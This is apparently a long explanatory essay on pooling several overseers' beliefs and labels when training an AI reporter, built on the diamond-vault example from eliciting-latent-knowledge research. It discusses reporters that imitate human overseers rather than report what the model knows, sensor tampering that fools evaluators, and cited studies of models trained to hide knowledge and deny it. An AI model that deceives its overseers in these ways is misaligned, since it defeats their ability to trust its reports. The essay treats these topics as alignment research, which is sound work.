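P(both) − P(alarm) × P(lock) = w₁ × w₂ × (p₁ − p₂) × (q₁ − q₂)

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. The product is zero only if the experts agree about the alarm, they agree about the lock, or one of them has no weight. Bradley and colleagues derive the same condition for equal weights.

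The logarithmic pool keeps the independence here, but it changes a probability that the experts agree on. Both give a 9% chance that only the alarm works, and the pool raises it to 25%. The linear pool never changes a probability that everyone shares. It also gives the same answer for an event whether a project pools the probabilities of all the states and then adds up the relevant ones, or asks only about the event and pools those answers.

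The logarithmic pool's advantage is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is taken into account before or after pooling. Suppose the experts learn that the alarm works. Their probabilities for the lock stay at 0.9 and 0.1, which pool to 0.5. Pooling first and then taking account of the alarm also gives 0.5. The linear pool gives 0.5 if the experts update first, but 0.82 if they pool first. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, cite a proof that no rule can have both this property and the linear pool's consistency under adding up, if it also respects complete agreement and doesn't just copy one expert.

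The pools also treat extreme answers differently. Etminani, Naghibzadeh and Peña note in *DemocraticOP* that if one expert gives an event zero probability and all the others give it 10%, the logarithmic pool gives it zero. The linear pool is less drastic, but it averages answers of 0, 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.5, which is far from what any of the three experts believes. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the logarithmic pool typically does better than the linear one on real forecasts, perhaps because it gives more weight to low probabilities. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) identifies cases in which an equally weighted logarithmic pool is exactly right, including when two reports merely repeat the same evidence.

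### Even a shared graph can break

The logarithmic pool solves the problem of lost independence for two variables and for some larger graphs, such as one in which a single cause has several otherwise unrelated effects. But it fails for the guard's original network, D → C ← T, in which the diamond and tampering independently affect what the screen shows.

A second guard might have the same graph and nearly the same numbers. Both guards put the chance that the diamond is gone at 10% and the chance of tampering at 5%. They disagree only about what the screen would show if the diamond were gone and the camera untouched. The first guard gives a 1% chance that it would show a diamond, while the second gives a 90% chance, thinking that old images linger on the screen.

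The equally weighted logarithmic pool lowers the chance that the diamond is gone to 4.7%, although both guards said 10%. It also makes tampering depend on the diamond, so that the probability of tampering is 5% if the diamond is there and 11% if it is gone. This happens because multiplying the guards' probabilities gives less weight to states they disagree about, and they disagree only when the diamond is gone and nobody has tampered. An accurate network for the pool would need an extra link between D and T.

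Pennock and Wellman prove that choosing another pool wouldn't help in general. They ask for four properties:

- If all the experts have exactly the same probabilities, the pool has them too.
- The pool doesn't always copy one particular expert.
- The relative probability of two states in the pool depends only on the experts' probabilities for those two states.
- If every expert considers two variables independent, the pool does too.

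With three or more variables, no rule has all four properties. The proof shows that only the linear pool has the first, third and fourth, and examples like the alarm and the lock show that the linear pool doesn't preserve independence unless one expert has all the weight. So even when experts agree on every arrow, their pooled distribution may not fit their shared graph unless the project gives up one of the other properties.

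Bradley and colleagues drop the third property, which is the easiest to question because it rules out using the shared graph to guide the pooling. They propose to settle the graph's structure first and then pool each table of conditional probabilities separately, which preserves the independences in the graph. For the alarm and the lock, this gives a probability of 0.5 for each and 0.25 for both. It also lets the aid agency give a climatologist more weight on rainfall and a political scientist more weight on conflict.

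But the results then depend on which way the arrows point. In one of Pennock and Wellman's examples, two experts agree on an arrow from a first event to a second, and averaging their tables gives the second event a probability of 52.5%. If they reverse the arrow and recalculate their tables without changing their beliefs, averaging gives the second event 63%. Pennock and Wellman prove that no reasonable way of pooling tables separately avoids this kind of discrepancy. The dependence is easier to defend if the arrows represent causes that everyone accepts, since reversing them would change what the experts believe.

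Pooling experts' probabilities on an agreed causal graph is harder to defend if some experts accepted the graph without believing it. Someone who thinks conflict causes poor harvests may be asked how likely conflict is given a poor harvest. Bradley and colleagues point out that the expert could treat the harvest as evidence about earlier conflict, imagine an outside intervention that ruins the harvest, or try to answer as if the agreed graph were true. The instructions should specify which interpretation to use.

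Etminani and colleagues also pool each number separately after agreeing on a structure, but they average only the largest cluster of similar answers. If the answers are 0, 0.7 and 0.8, they discard the 0 and get 0.75. They justify this by assuming that outliers are poor experts, but the method would also discard a lone museum registrar's answer if it differed from the insurers' answers.

### When an average is coherent

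Disagreement can still be represented coherently, despite the failures above. A linear pool of complete probability distributions is always a valid probability distribution, because averaging keeps the numbers non-negative and their sum equal to one. The same holds for the vault votes if a project keeps the shares. Two thirds of the overseers say the diamond is inside, two thirds say the camera is untouched, and one third say both and call the vault secure. Together, these shares are valid probabilities. The contradiction appears when the project rounds each one to "yes" or "no" separately.

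The loop of arrows disappears in the same way. Giving each of the three famine graphs a probability of one third is coherent and gives each arrow in the loop a probability of two thirds. The loop itself has probability zero because no graph contains all three arrows.

Projects can't always pool one question at a time, even if they keep the shares. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) proves that, for a very broad class of question sets, a rule that pools each question separately and respects consensus must be linear. Linear pooling is coherent for the probabilities that the alarm works, that the lock works, and that both work. But averaging the experts' answers to "If the alarm works, how likely is the lock to work?" gives 0.5, while dividing the pooled probability that both work (0.41) by the pooled probability that the alarm works (0.5) gives 0.82. To stay coherent, a project has to pool the unconditional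 probabilities and then divide.

The 0.82 also makes sense if one of the two experts is right and nobody knows which. If the alarm works, the first expert is right with probability 0.9, so the lock has a 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 chance of working. The alarm and the lock are linked because we don't know which expert to believe. The link is a mistake only if someone reads the pool as one person's model and concludes that fixing the alarm would help the lock.

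Representing the linear pool as a single Bayesian network makes that misreading more likely, and Pennock and Wellman show that the network would generally need to connect every pair of variables. A project can instead keep each person's network, calculate the probabilities it needs from each one, and average the results. The pool then stays coherent without merging the networks' structures, although the project has to store and run several networks.

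When overseers mean different things by the same words, even a coherent average of their answers may measure the wrong thing. When four insurers and one registrar see a diamond leave the vault and come back, 80% of them say it was "kept safe". That is the correct probability that a randomly chosen overseer would say "yes", but it is not the probability that the diamond was kept safe, because all five know exactly where it was all day.

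## What a reporter learns from mixed labels

A project can end up with an average like this without deciding to pool anything, because training one reporter on several overseers' labels averages those labels.

Suppose overseer A supplies 60% of the labels and overseer B supplies 40%, spread at random over the examples, and the reporter doesn't see who gave which label. Some examples show a diamond that somebody took out of the vault and put back. A answers "yes" to "Was it kept safe?" and B answers "no". The reporter gives a probability q to "yes". A common way to score it is *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual label. Its average loss on these examples is

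L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.6.

| Reporter's probability of "yes" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.99 (confident, in A's concept) | 1.85 |
| 0.01 (confident, in B's concept) | 2.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 |

Faithfully reporting either person's concept costs far more than a shrug, and the best answer is the overseers' shares of the labels.

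Anyone who uses the reporter to choose between plans will read the 0.6 as uncertainty about what will happen to the diamond. Under one plan, somebody is certain to borrow the diamond for an hour and return it. Under another, the diamond has a 60% chance of never leaving and a 40% chance of disappearing for good. The reporter gives both plans a 0.6 chance of keeping the diamond safe. More information about the vault could settle whether the diamond will disappear under the second plan, but it wouldn't change the 0.6 for the first.

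For any example x, the best answer under log loss is

q(x) = s₁(x)p₁(x) + s₂(x)p₂(x) + … + sₙ(x)pₙ(x)

where pᵢ(x) is the probability that overseer i says "yes" and sᵢ(x) is that overseer's share of the labels on examples the reporter can't tell apart from x. This is a linear pool whose weights come from the work schedule. If B works nights and the recordings carry a time stamp, a returned diamond will count as mostly safe by day and mostly unsafe after dark.

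What the reporter learns still depends on staffing even if each example's label is first decided by majority vote. With three labelers per example, drawn at random from a large pool in which 60% think like A, A's side wins 65% of the majority votes, so the reporter learns 0.65. With five labelers it learns 0.68.

### Which reporter the labels favour

Both A and B saw everything that happened to the diamond, so their disagreement doesn't by itself give a human simulator an advantage. A translator could learn both concepts, apply each to the predictor's facts, and report the weighted average. It would answer 0.6 and have the same loss as a simulator that imitates the whole team. A direct translator into one person's concept, which is probably what the project wanted, would have a higher loss.

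A simulator gains an advantage over a translator when the labels follow a pattern that neither the facts nor the overseers' concepts explain. For example, B might suspect tampering whenever the picture flickers and answer "no", even on days when the diamond never moved. A simulator of B can predict those labels from the flicker, but a translator can't, because the predictor represents the diamond as on its pedestal throughout. Careless mistakes matter less if they are random, because no reporter can predict them.

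In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues write that getting equal loss for the two reporters requires, in some sense, "zero systematic error". If training has some built-in preference for the translator, that preference can outweigh a few such errors, but nobody knows how many. They say a project that collects a billion labels might need an error rate of one in a billion. If 10,000 labels were enough to train the reporter, any rate well below one in 10,000 would do.

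A rough calculation shows why the limit could be so strict. It treats training as a search for the program that minimises its own length plus the bits needed to encode the labels given its predictions. Among a billion labels, one systematic error per million makes 1,000 errors. Encoding each wrong label takes about 6.6 more bits with a translator that gives it a 1% chance than with a simulator that gives it 99%. The total difference is about 6,600 bits, less than a kilobyte, so the translator would have to be shorter than the simulator by at least that much to be selected. Actual training doesn't minimise this sum exactly, but the trade-off is similar.

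Disagreements about meaning are much more common than one in a million. If returned diamonds make up 1% of the examples, B's labels contradict a translator into A's concept on 0.4% of all examples, which is four million times the one-in-a-billion rate. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the number of contradictions grows in proportion to the amount of data.

### Penalising only confident mistakes

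Christiano and colleagues' first remedy is to have a person compare the reporter's answer with an alternative generated by developers, rather than train the reporter to match the person's own answer. The loss is 1 if the person finds the reporter's answer unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. An honest reporter is then no longer penalized for arbitrary choices of wording or for guessing where the evidence is thin.

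This works for an overseer who is unsure. But on the returned diamond, A is confident that "no" is wrong and B is equally confident that "yes" is wrong, so the result depends on which overseer's confidence is used.

| Who can impose the penalty | Average penalty for "yes" | Average penalty for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer per example, A 60% of the time | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Either overseer | 1 | 1 |
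| Both overseers together | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, a reporter that says "yes" with probability q has an average penalty of 0.4q + 0.6(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 1. The forgiving loss therefore teaches it to say "yes" every time, whereas log loss would have taught it a probability of 0.6. Its answers then show no trace of B's concept, not even a probability that might suggest the labels were mixed. Under the other two rules, training favors neither "yes" nor "no", so the answer depends on whatever preference the training method already has. If the reporter may answer in a sentence, "It left and came back" should avoid the penalty under all three rules.

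The appendix also proposes an AI critic that points out ways a person's answer might be wrong, so that the person withholds judgement more often. A critic can tell B that the flicker came from a loose cable. The overseers aren't missing any facts about the returned diamond, but the critic could still warn each of them that colleagues use the phrase differently.

A third idea is to find the few labels that push the reporter towards simulation, then discard them or have someone label them more carefully. If B is one registrar among many insurers, B's labels on returned diamonds are the sort of rare, influential data this would pick out. Discarding them removes the minority concept, and if B relabels them carefully, B will give the same answers.

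### Is a crowd harder to simulate than one person?

Adding overseers who disagree makes both the simulator and the translator longer. The simulator has to contain the network of everyone it imitates, and the translator needs a dictionary for every concept that differs. Training often prefers simpler programs, but because both grow, disagreement doesn't necessarily favor the translator. The comparison below is based on reasoning about program length, not on experiments.

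Suppose an inference method takes 500 units of program, one overseer's network takes 1,000, and a second overseer's network adds 100 because the two networks mostly overlap. The simulator then takes 1,500 units for one overseer and 1,600 for two. Let D be the number of units in the translator's dictionary for one overseer.

| Overseers | Simulator | Translator | Translator is shorter if |
|---|---|---|---|
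| One | 1,500 | D | D is below 1,500 |
| Two, who differ only in arrows and probabilities | 1,600 | D | D is below 1,600 |
| Two, whose concepts differ by a tenth | 1,600 | 1.1D | D is below 1,455 |

Differences in belief between overseers help the translator, because it doesn't need to know what they believe, but differences in meaning can hurt it. Neither changes the threshold much, while D can grow without limit as the predictor grows, which was the original worry about simplicity.

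The last row may overstate the difficulty for concepts like "kept safe". Once a translator has computed whether the diamond was in the vault at each moment, adding the second overseer's version takes one extra line, however large the predictor is. A second dictionary makes the translator much longer only when the overseers' most basic concepts differ, so that the translator has to build both versions from the predictor's own variables.

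The simulator could also be simplified by imitating one composite labeler who says "yes" to returned diamonds 60% of the time, without representing anybody in particular. Christiano and colleagues also point out that a predictor probably already has a good model of human behaviour, which the reporter could reuse. If the predictor was trained on the writing of millions of people, the reporter might be able to simulate a whole team of overseers with almost no added machinery. So having many overseers gives little reason to expect the reporter to be a translator.

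### When overseers compare answers

Developers often ask people which of two answers is better and use their choices to train a *reward model* that scores answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse what happens when the model's input omits something that affects those choices, which they call *hidden context*. Their main examples include the identity of the person choosing and differences in how people interpret the instructions.

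The standard method assumes that someone prefers answer a to answer b with probability e^u(a) ÷ (e^u(a) + e^u(b)), where u is the score. It then finds the scores that best fit the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with hidden context, the resulting scores rank answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often.

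This can give a result that is neither the average nor the majority's choice. Suppose the reporter can describe the returned diamond as "Safe", "Not safe", or "Not safe, and it never came back". The last description is false, since the diamond did come back. A prefers the three in that order. B prefers "Not safe" and ranks "Safe" last, below the false description, because the false description still gives the verdict B considers correct.

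| Answer | Chance of beating "Safe" | Chance of beating "Not safe" | Chance of beating the false answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| "Not safe" | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| "Not safe, and it never came back" | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

"Not safe" gets the highest score, although 60% of the choices put "Safe" above it. If developers drop the false answer, which nobody ranks first, "Safe" wins. So what a reporter learns from the same two people depends on which other answers the developers happened to include.

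The rule also gives people a reason to misreport, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If A pretends to prefer the false answer to "Not safe", the average for "Not safe" falls to 40% and "Safe" ranks first.

Asking for numerical ratings and fitting them by least squares would instead recover the average rating, which reflects how strongly people feel. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly wealthy students to say less about a grant for poorer ones. Most users mildly prefer other content, but a minority lose something important, so average ratings would favour mentioning the grant. The paper proves that no method can always recover those averages from comparisons alone. But for a question like "kept safe", strength of feeling is a doubtful guide, because an overseer who cares more isn't more likely to be using the right concept.

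To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. They then calculate

r² = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + average variance within an answer's range)

A low r² means that much of the variation in scores comes from information the model doesn't have. One test used a public set of comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The first version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for both together. The second gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

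An r² of 0.53 indicates mixed data in one version and unmixed data in the other, so an r² means little without a comparison. A project could train the same kind of model on each overseer's labels separately and see whether combining the labels lowers r². Careless choices also lower r², so a low value shows that something is missing but not what it is.

The ranges can also help a reward model avoid harmful responses. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. With the second version, scoring each response near the bottom of its range cut that to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. In the vault, the same method would mark down any plan the overseers disagree about. That may be wise, but it would let the overseer with the strictest concept veto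 a plan.

### Modeling what an evaluator believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) takes a different approach to flawed feedback. It starts from an old experiment in which a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and evaluators watching on video approved because they thought the hand had grasped it. If developers know what the evaluators believed, they can credit the approval to grasping rather than hovering.

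The theory describes an event by a list of features. Let λ be the features the event really has, ε the features the evaluator believes it has, and R the value the evaluator places on each one. The evaluator's feedback is the sum of ε × R over the features, while the event's real value is the sum of λ × R. If developers know ε and λ, they can solve for R from the feedback and then use λ and R to calculate the event's real value.

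Sometimes several values of R fit the feedback equally well. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if every real combination of features can be written as a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator believes in at some point. The evaluator can be wrong about many events and still meet this condition, provided their beliefs vary enough. But if a guard never believes that tampering has occurred, no feedback from that guard can show how bad they consider it.

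The paper covers one evaluator, but the same algebra shows what happens when a developer mixes feedback from two:

average feedback = 0.6 × (sum of ε_A × R_A) + 0.4 × (sum of ε_B × R_B)

Evaluator A values only whether a diamond is in the vault at closing time, and evaluator B values only whether it never left the vault. Both know that the diamond left and came back before closing. A approves and B disapproves, and because A gives 60% of the feedback, the average is 0.6. A developer who assumes a single evaluator with accurate beliefs will wrongly infer one person who gives the first feature a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of 0.4. The average also fits a single evaluator who values only the second feature and mistakenly thinks there is a 60% chance that the diamond never left. Without knowing who gave which feedback, the developer can't tell from this case alone whether the evaluators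 value different things or one evaluator has a false belief.

Lang and Forré suggest using a capable AI model's internal features for λ. They would use the same model for ε, but limit it to human ability, perhaps by prompting it to think "like a typical human evaluator". They call that step the most speculative part of the proposal and haven't tested it. It also isn't clear whom the prompt would describe when the team includes both A and B.

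### Alice, Bob and later experiments

An early experiment trained models on labels from two characters, though for a different purpose. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained a separate copy of each of eight small language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, giving 96 models. The labels were correct if the prompt named "Alice" and followed a faulty rule if it named "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

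The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, on Alice's examples and tested them on Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes usually still gave the correct answer when the model gave Bob's. The researchers measured success by how often a true statement scored higher than a false one. On that measure, the best probe closed 89% of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's. When trained only on easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it closed 75%. In later layers, some probes matched the model's output instead.

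So a model can learn two people's answers and still keep one internal record that doesn't depend on who is speaking. This is encouraging for the vault example, because a predictor could still represent the diamond's whole history while a reporter trained on mixed labels outputs 0.6. But the models never had to average the two people's answers, because the prompts named the character. The vault example also differs in that neither A nor B is wrong, as Bob was.

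Methods that look for a truth-like pattern without labels did worse on mixed data. Two of them closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy examples, but only 15% and 36% when trained on all examples, including Bob's.

Mallen and colleagues had also built detectors that flagged Bob's answers as abnormal, with near-perfect scores on many question sets. A follow-up, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), suggests that using a single name for each role had made detection look easier than it was. The researchers suspected that the detectors were recognising the name, so they replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names for each role and tested on names the detectors hadn't seen. Detection got worse or failed to improve on every task but one, and no detector worked for all models and tasks. They also noticed that models often learned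 the correct answers first and Bob's errors later. If the same happens with mixed labels, stopping training early could hide a minority's pattern without resolving the disagreement.

Later research studied models that conceal what they know. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it, and recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal state. Later that year, a larger benchmark, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective methods for revealing the fact wrote the opening words of a reply and let the model finish it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside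 the model to report on its internal state, and *MechELK* (2026) identifies hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's output is wrong or evasive.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared what six open-weight models represented with what they answered when asked whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and further training as an assistant made the answers worse on average. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to one model's training data, its answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically reversed on chat messages, while its representation of the texts changed little.

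This evidence suggests that labels mostly affect how a model turns what it represents into an answer, and that a small number of labels can set the direction. Those labels were all correct but still produced reversed answers on a kind of text they didn't cover. Similarly, labels that A and B agree on from days when the diamond stayed put or vanished don't guarantee anything about the model's answers for the day it comes back.

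### Signs of trouble

A few quick tests can show that a reporter has learned a mixture. The easiest is to ask related questions and compare the answers. Suppose A gave 60% of the labels for "Was the diamond kept safe?" but only 20% of the labels for "Was its safety breached?" On a returned diamond, the reporter will learn to give "yes" a probability of 0.6 for the first question and 0.8 for the second. The two should add up to 1, because each question is the negation of the other. Even if A's shares are equal, rounding each answer to "yes" or "no" can produce the contradictions of majority voting.

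Contradictions can also arise when people don't understand an action's effects. Christiano and colleagues describe an action that looks harmless but makes tampering far more likely. After this action, the diamond looks safe half the time, nearly always because of tampering. When the diamond looks safe, a human simulator treats a successful defence and tampering as equally likely explanations. Across many cases, it reports a 25% chance of each but only a 0.5% chance of both, where independence would give about 6%. A direct translator reports a 1% chance of a successful defence, a 49% chance of tampering and a 0.5% chance of both, which is what independence implies. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising negative correlations like the human simulator's.

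Mixed overseers can produce the same symptom without any simulation. Suppose a cleaner knocks the camera on the day the diamond leaves and returns. Overseer A says "safe, no tampering" and Overseer B says "not safe, tampering". The reporter learns 0.6 for "safe" and 0.4 for "tampering", but zero for both together, because neither overseer gives that combination. The penalty could push training away from accurately recording both overseers' concepts.

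Middling probabilities on fully known facts are a clearer sign that the reporter's answer reflects the mix of overseers. Developers can give the reporter staged examples with the complete history and see whether its answer moves towards 0 or 1. Careless slips explain only a small part of the gap between 0.6 and 1. At the 6.4% slip rate estimated from the animal and politician experiment, overseers who share a concept would teach the reporter to answer 0.94. A more direct test is to retrain the reporter after reversing the shares of overseers who hold each concept. If its answer drops from 0.6 to 0.4 while the facts stay the same, the answer was tracking those shares.

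Language models don't always handle probabilities correctly, so a reporter's raw numbers need some care. When Laubrock told models how common AI-written texts were, the base models adjusted their answers too little and most of the assistant versions adjusted too much. A reporter might report a 60% share as 0.9. Comparing its answers before and after a change in the facts or the shares is safer than trusting any single figure.

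Developers should also score the reporter separately against each overseer's labels. Suppose 30 days in 100 have a returned diamond and the reporter gives the more likely answer, "yes", on all of them. It matches A every day and B on 70% of days. Because A supplied more of the labels, the reporter's overall accuracy is 88%, the same rate at which people in that experiment matched their own earlier answers. Someone who saw only the total could blame the other 12% on carelessness. Scoring by overseer requires storing each labeler's name with each label, even if the reporter never receives it.

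## Bringing overseers to a shared model before they label

If overseers settled on one conceptual model before labeling, a reporter would not have to learn a mixture of their models. The overseers could work out the shared model among themselves, or a developer could write it down for them. Everyone would then label with the same variables and boundaries, so the labels could form a logically coherent target. Discussion can also change the overseers' answers, whereas voting rules and averages only combine finished ones.

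### A panel for the vault

The best-known procedure for structured discussion is *Delphi*. Panelists who don't know one another's identities each answer a question alone. A facilitator shows them the group's answers, asks them to answer again, and combines the final answers. Answering alone keeps people from anchoring on whoever speaks first, and anonymity makes them less likely to defer to rank.

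Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020), in *BARD*, adapted Delphi to Bayesian networks. Their system is a website where a small group builds a network together. The group goes through the same cycle for the variables, then for the arrows, and then for the probabilities. For the variables in the vault, the cycle might go like this:

1. Each overseer works alone and lists the variables, their possible values and a definition of each. Overseer A defines "kept safe" as being in the vault at closing time, and overseer B defines it as never having left.
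2. Each overseer publishes the list under a pseudonym. Only people who have published can open the other lists.
3. The overseers discuss their reasons in a forum. A explains why an insurer would use the first definition, and B explains why a museum registrar would use the second.
4. Anyone persuaded by these reasons revises their own list.
5. The facilitator writes a group version, invites comments, and settles any remaining disputes by combining lists or adopting one person's.

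Once the networks are complete, the overseers can enter test cases into them. For example, a case in which a diamond leaves at noon and returns at three would show that two networks with identical graphs give different answers.

Exchanging reasons matters because B can't do much with a bare "yes" from A. *Improving the Delphi process* (Bolger and Wright, 2011) proposes that panelists' detailed reasoning is the best clue to the truth, and that facilitators should collect it and feed it back to the group.

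Unlike classic Delphi, BARD lets panelists see each other's work directly and move at their own pace, because several formal rounds for every step would take too long. Nicholson and colleagues concede that this may bring back some of the biases that Delphi was designed to remove. BARD also lets the facilitator give panelists unequal weight, so the facilitator's preference could settle a dispute over "kept safe".

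A labeling project should probably spend more time on definitions than a BARD group does, because definitions matter most for a direct translator. BARD groups are asked to describe each variable but don't have to. A labeling project should require these descriptions and have the panel test each definition on awkward cases. If the project also needs shared probabilities, the panel could start by ranking them, since the swine fever experts agreed much more on the order than on the numbers.

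### Better answers or closer agreement?

*Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) describes the main test of the whole system. The researchers randomly assigned 198 people to use BARD in 25 teams of six to nine, and 58 to work alone with Google's office software, a setup that resembles how intelligence analysts usually work. Those working alone also received some training in calculating probabilities by hand.

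Participants had five weeks to work through three reasoning problems. About half dropped out, which left teams with about five active members. Markers scored the written reports against a list of the correct answers and the observations a good justification should include.

Teams earned 41% of the available points on average, and individuals earned 17%. *Glass's Δ* (the gap between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the individuals' scores) was 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 for the three problems. If individuals' scores follow a bell curve, a Δ of 1.6 means the average team scored higher than about 95% of people working alone.

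The experiment measured an improvement in answers, but it didn't measure whether team members came to agree more closely. Each team handed in one report, and the researchers didn't compare how much its members' networks differed before and after discussion. The problems also supplied all the probabilities, so each had a correct solution.

BARD's training problem is similar. A swimmer fails two drug tests, which raises the probability of cheating to 96%. The probability then drops to 49% because the swimmer takes a medicine that can cause a positive result. Two people who calculate different numbers can find out which of them made a mistake, but A and B can't do that when they disagree about "kept safe".

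The researchers also didn't test teams without BARD, so it is unclear how much the discussion contributed. In an earlier experiment, people who used BARD alone scored 48%, compared with 32% for a control group, an effect size (Δ) of 0.8. The researchers take the larger effect for teams, 1.7 on average, as a sign that group work helped. But the teams scored lower than the earlier solo users, and their effect was larger because their control group scored much lower. The researchers also recruited and paid participants differently in the two experiments, so comparing the results can't show whether group work helped.

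Teams could also have gained just by choosing their best report. The facilitator could submit the best individual report, and when no facilitator submitted anything, the software usually chose the report with the highest ratings. Suppose five people write reports independently, the quality of the reports follows a bell curve, and the team always recognises the best one. That report will on average be 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical report, even if nobody has changed their mind.

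Another experiment by the BARD team suggests that choosing among people's models by rating them works well. In *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*, Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues had people draw a network's structure, rate six other people's versions, and then revise their own. The revised structures were closer to the correct one than the first drafts, but the top-rated structures were better still.

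A labeling project could therefore get a good model quickly by letting its panel vote for the best draft. Panelists who voted for a different draft would then have to label with the winning one, and some might keep using their own model.

### What gets lost in the merge

Health researchers use a similar process to draw causal graphs. They want to find *confounders*, variables that influence both a treatment and its outcome, so that they can adjust for them. Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, describe a workshop about online consultations with English doctors. The 20 participants included patients, clinicians, researchers, health service managers and people from industry. The method has four phases:

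- *Brainstorming*: small groups draft a graph.
- *Refinement*: each group concentrates on one outcome. Ideally, it starts with every possible arrow and argues for each removal, so that a missing arrow is a deliberate choice.
- *Exposition*: the participants comment on a graph that the researchers drew from published studies.
- *Reconciliation*: the researchers combine the graphs and send the result back for approval.

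For one group's question, the participants' graph and the researchers' graph shared seven confounders. Six others appeared only in the researchers' graph, and two, patients' level of English and their digital skills, appeared only in the participants' graph. The final graph kept all 15.

The two-and-a-half-hour workshop was too short, so the researchers had to fill in missing arrows themselves, and they emailed their literature-based graph to participants instead of discussing it. Few participants replied. A project that treats silence as approval could end up with a "shared" model that mostly reflects the views of whoever merged the graphs. Rodrigues and colleagues also warn that consensus isn't always possible, so a team may finish with several graphs.

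Keeping every panel member's suggestions works well for a list of variables, because the panel can add "digital skills" to a graph without removing anything else. But this approach can't settle where a concept's boundary lies, because the panel can't give "kept safe" both A's definition and B's.

In *Building causal models in pain research*, De Paepe, Gibby and colleagues (2025) adapted the four phases and kept their sources separate until the end. They asked whether poor executive functioning, such as trouble holding attention or switching between tasks, keeps people in severe chronic pain. They built one graph with eight researchers, another with seven people who live with chronic pain, and a third from five published studies. The patients met separately so that everyone would feel free to speak.

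The final graph had 18 confounders, while the published studies had adjusted for between one and eight. The patients had suggested 60 factors, many of which overlapped with the researchers' own. The researchers added four of the patients' ideas: inconsistent care, pacing, side effects of medication, and trauma later in life. They left out others, including the weather, pets, social support, and brain fog. Two of the seven patients had named the weather among the three things that affected their pain most.

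The researchers published these exclusions in full, and there may be good reasons for them. The weather can make pain worse without affecting executive functioning, so it needn't be a confounder. But the patients had also answered a different question, because the facilitators asked them in everyday language about "thinking patterns" and "chronic pain experience", while the researchers were studying scores on a particular test and a precisely defined pain outcome. No patients attended the final merging workshop, so they couldn't point out anything the researchers had misunderstood.

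After the merge, the researchers still disagreed about whether lifestyle was a confounder or a step by which executive functioning affects pain. They narrowed lifestyle to diet, exercise, smoking and sticking to treatment, classed it as a step, and planned to run the analysis both ways. A labeling panel could likewise record a disputed boundary and check later whether the choice changes the reporter's answers.

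The team wrote most of its definitions after drawing the graph, and only then noticed that some variables overlapped, such as "pain anxiety" and "pain-related fear". This is another reason to write definitions first.

### Written definitions

Most labelers never join a panel and instead receive written guidelines, or a *rubric* that lists what to check. AI developers also publish *specifications* of how their AI systems should behave, which both people and AI systems use to judge answers. Readers of these documents are expected to apply a model that someone else has already chosen.

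Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two reasons for collecting labels. A *prescriptive* project aims to have everyone apply one view, such as a company's content policy, while a *descriptive* project aims to record the views people hold. They consider both legitimate but argue that a project should choose between them, because otherwise its labels will neither reflect one view consistently nor give a clear picture of many.

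They gave 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people, who had to decide whether each post was hateful.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

*Kappa* corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

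The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the group that relied on personal feeling, chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement.

The short definition did not increase agreement between people, but the detailed guidelines increased it a lot. In the vault example, telling labelers that "kept safe" means "protected from theft and loss" would probably not resolve the disagreement between A and B. They need a rule for diamonds that leave the vault and later come back.

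People can reach high agreement by following a bad rule. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, list "Detailed Guidelines Help" among seven myths about labeling. In their experience, more precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, because they forced people to give answers they didn't believe.

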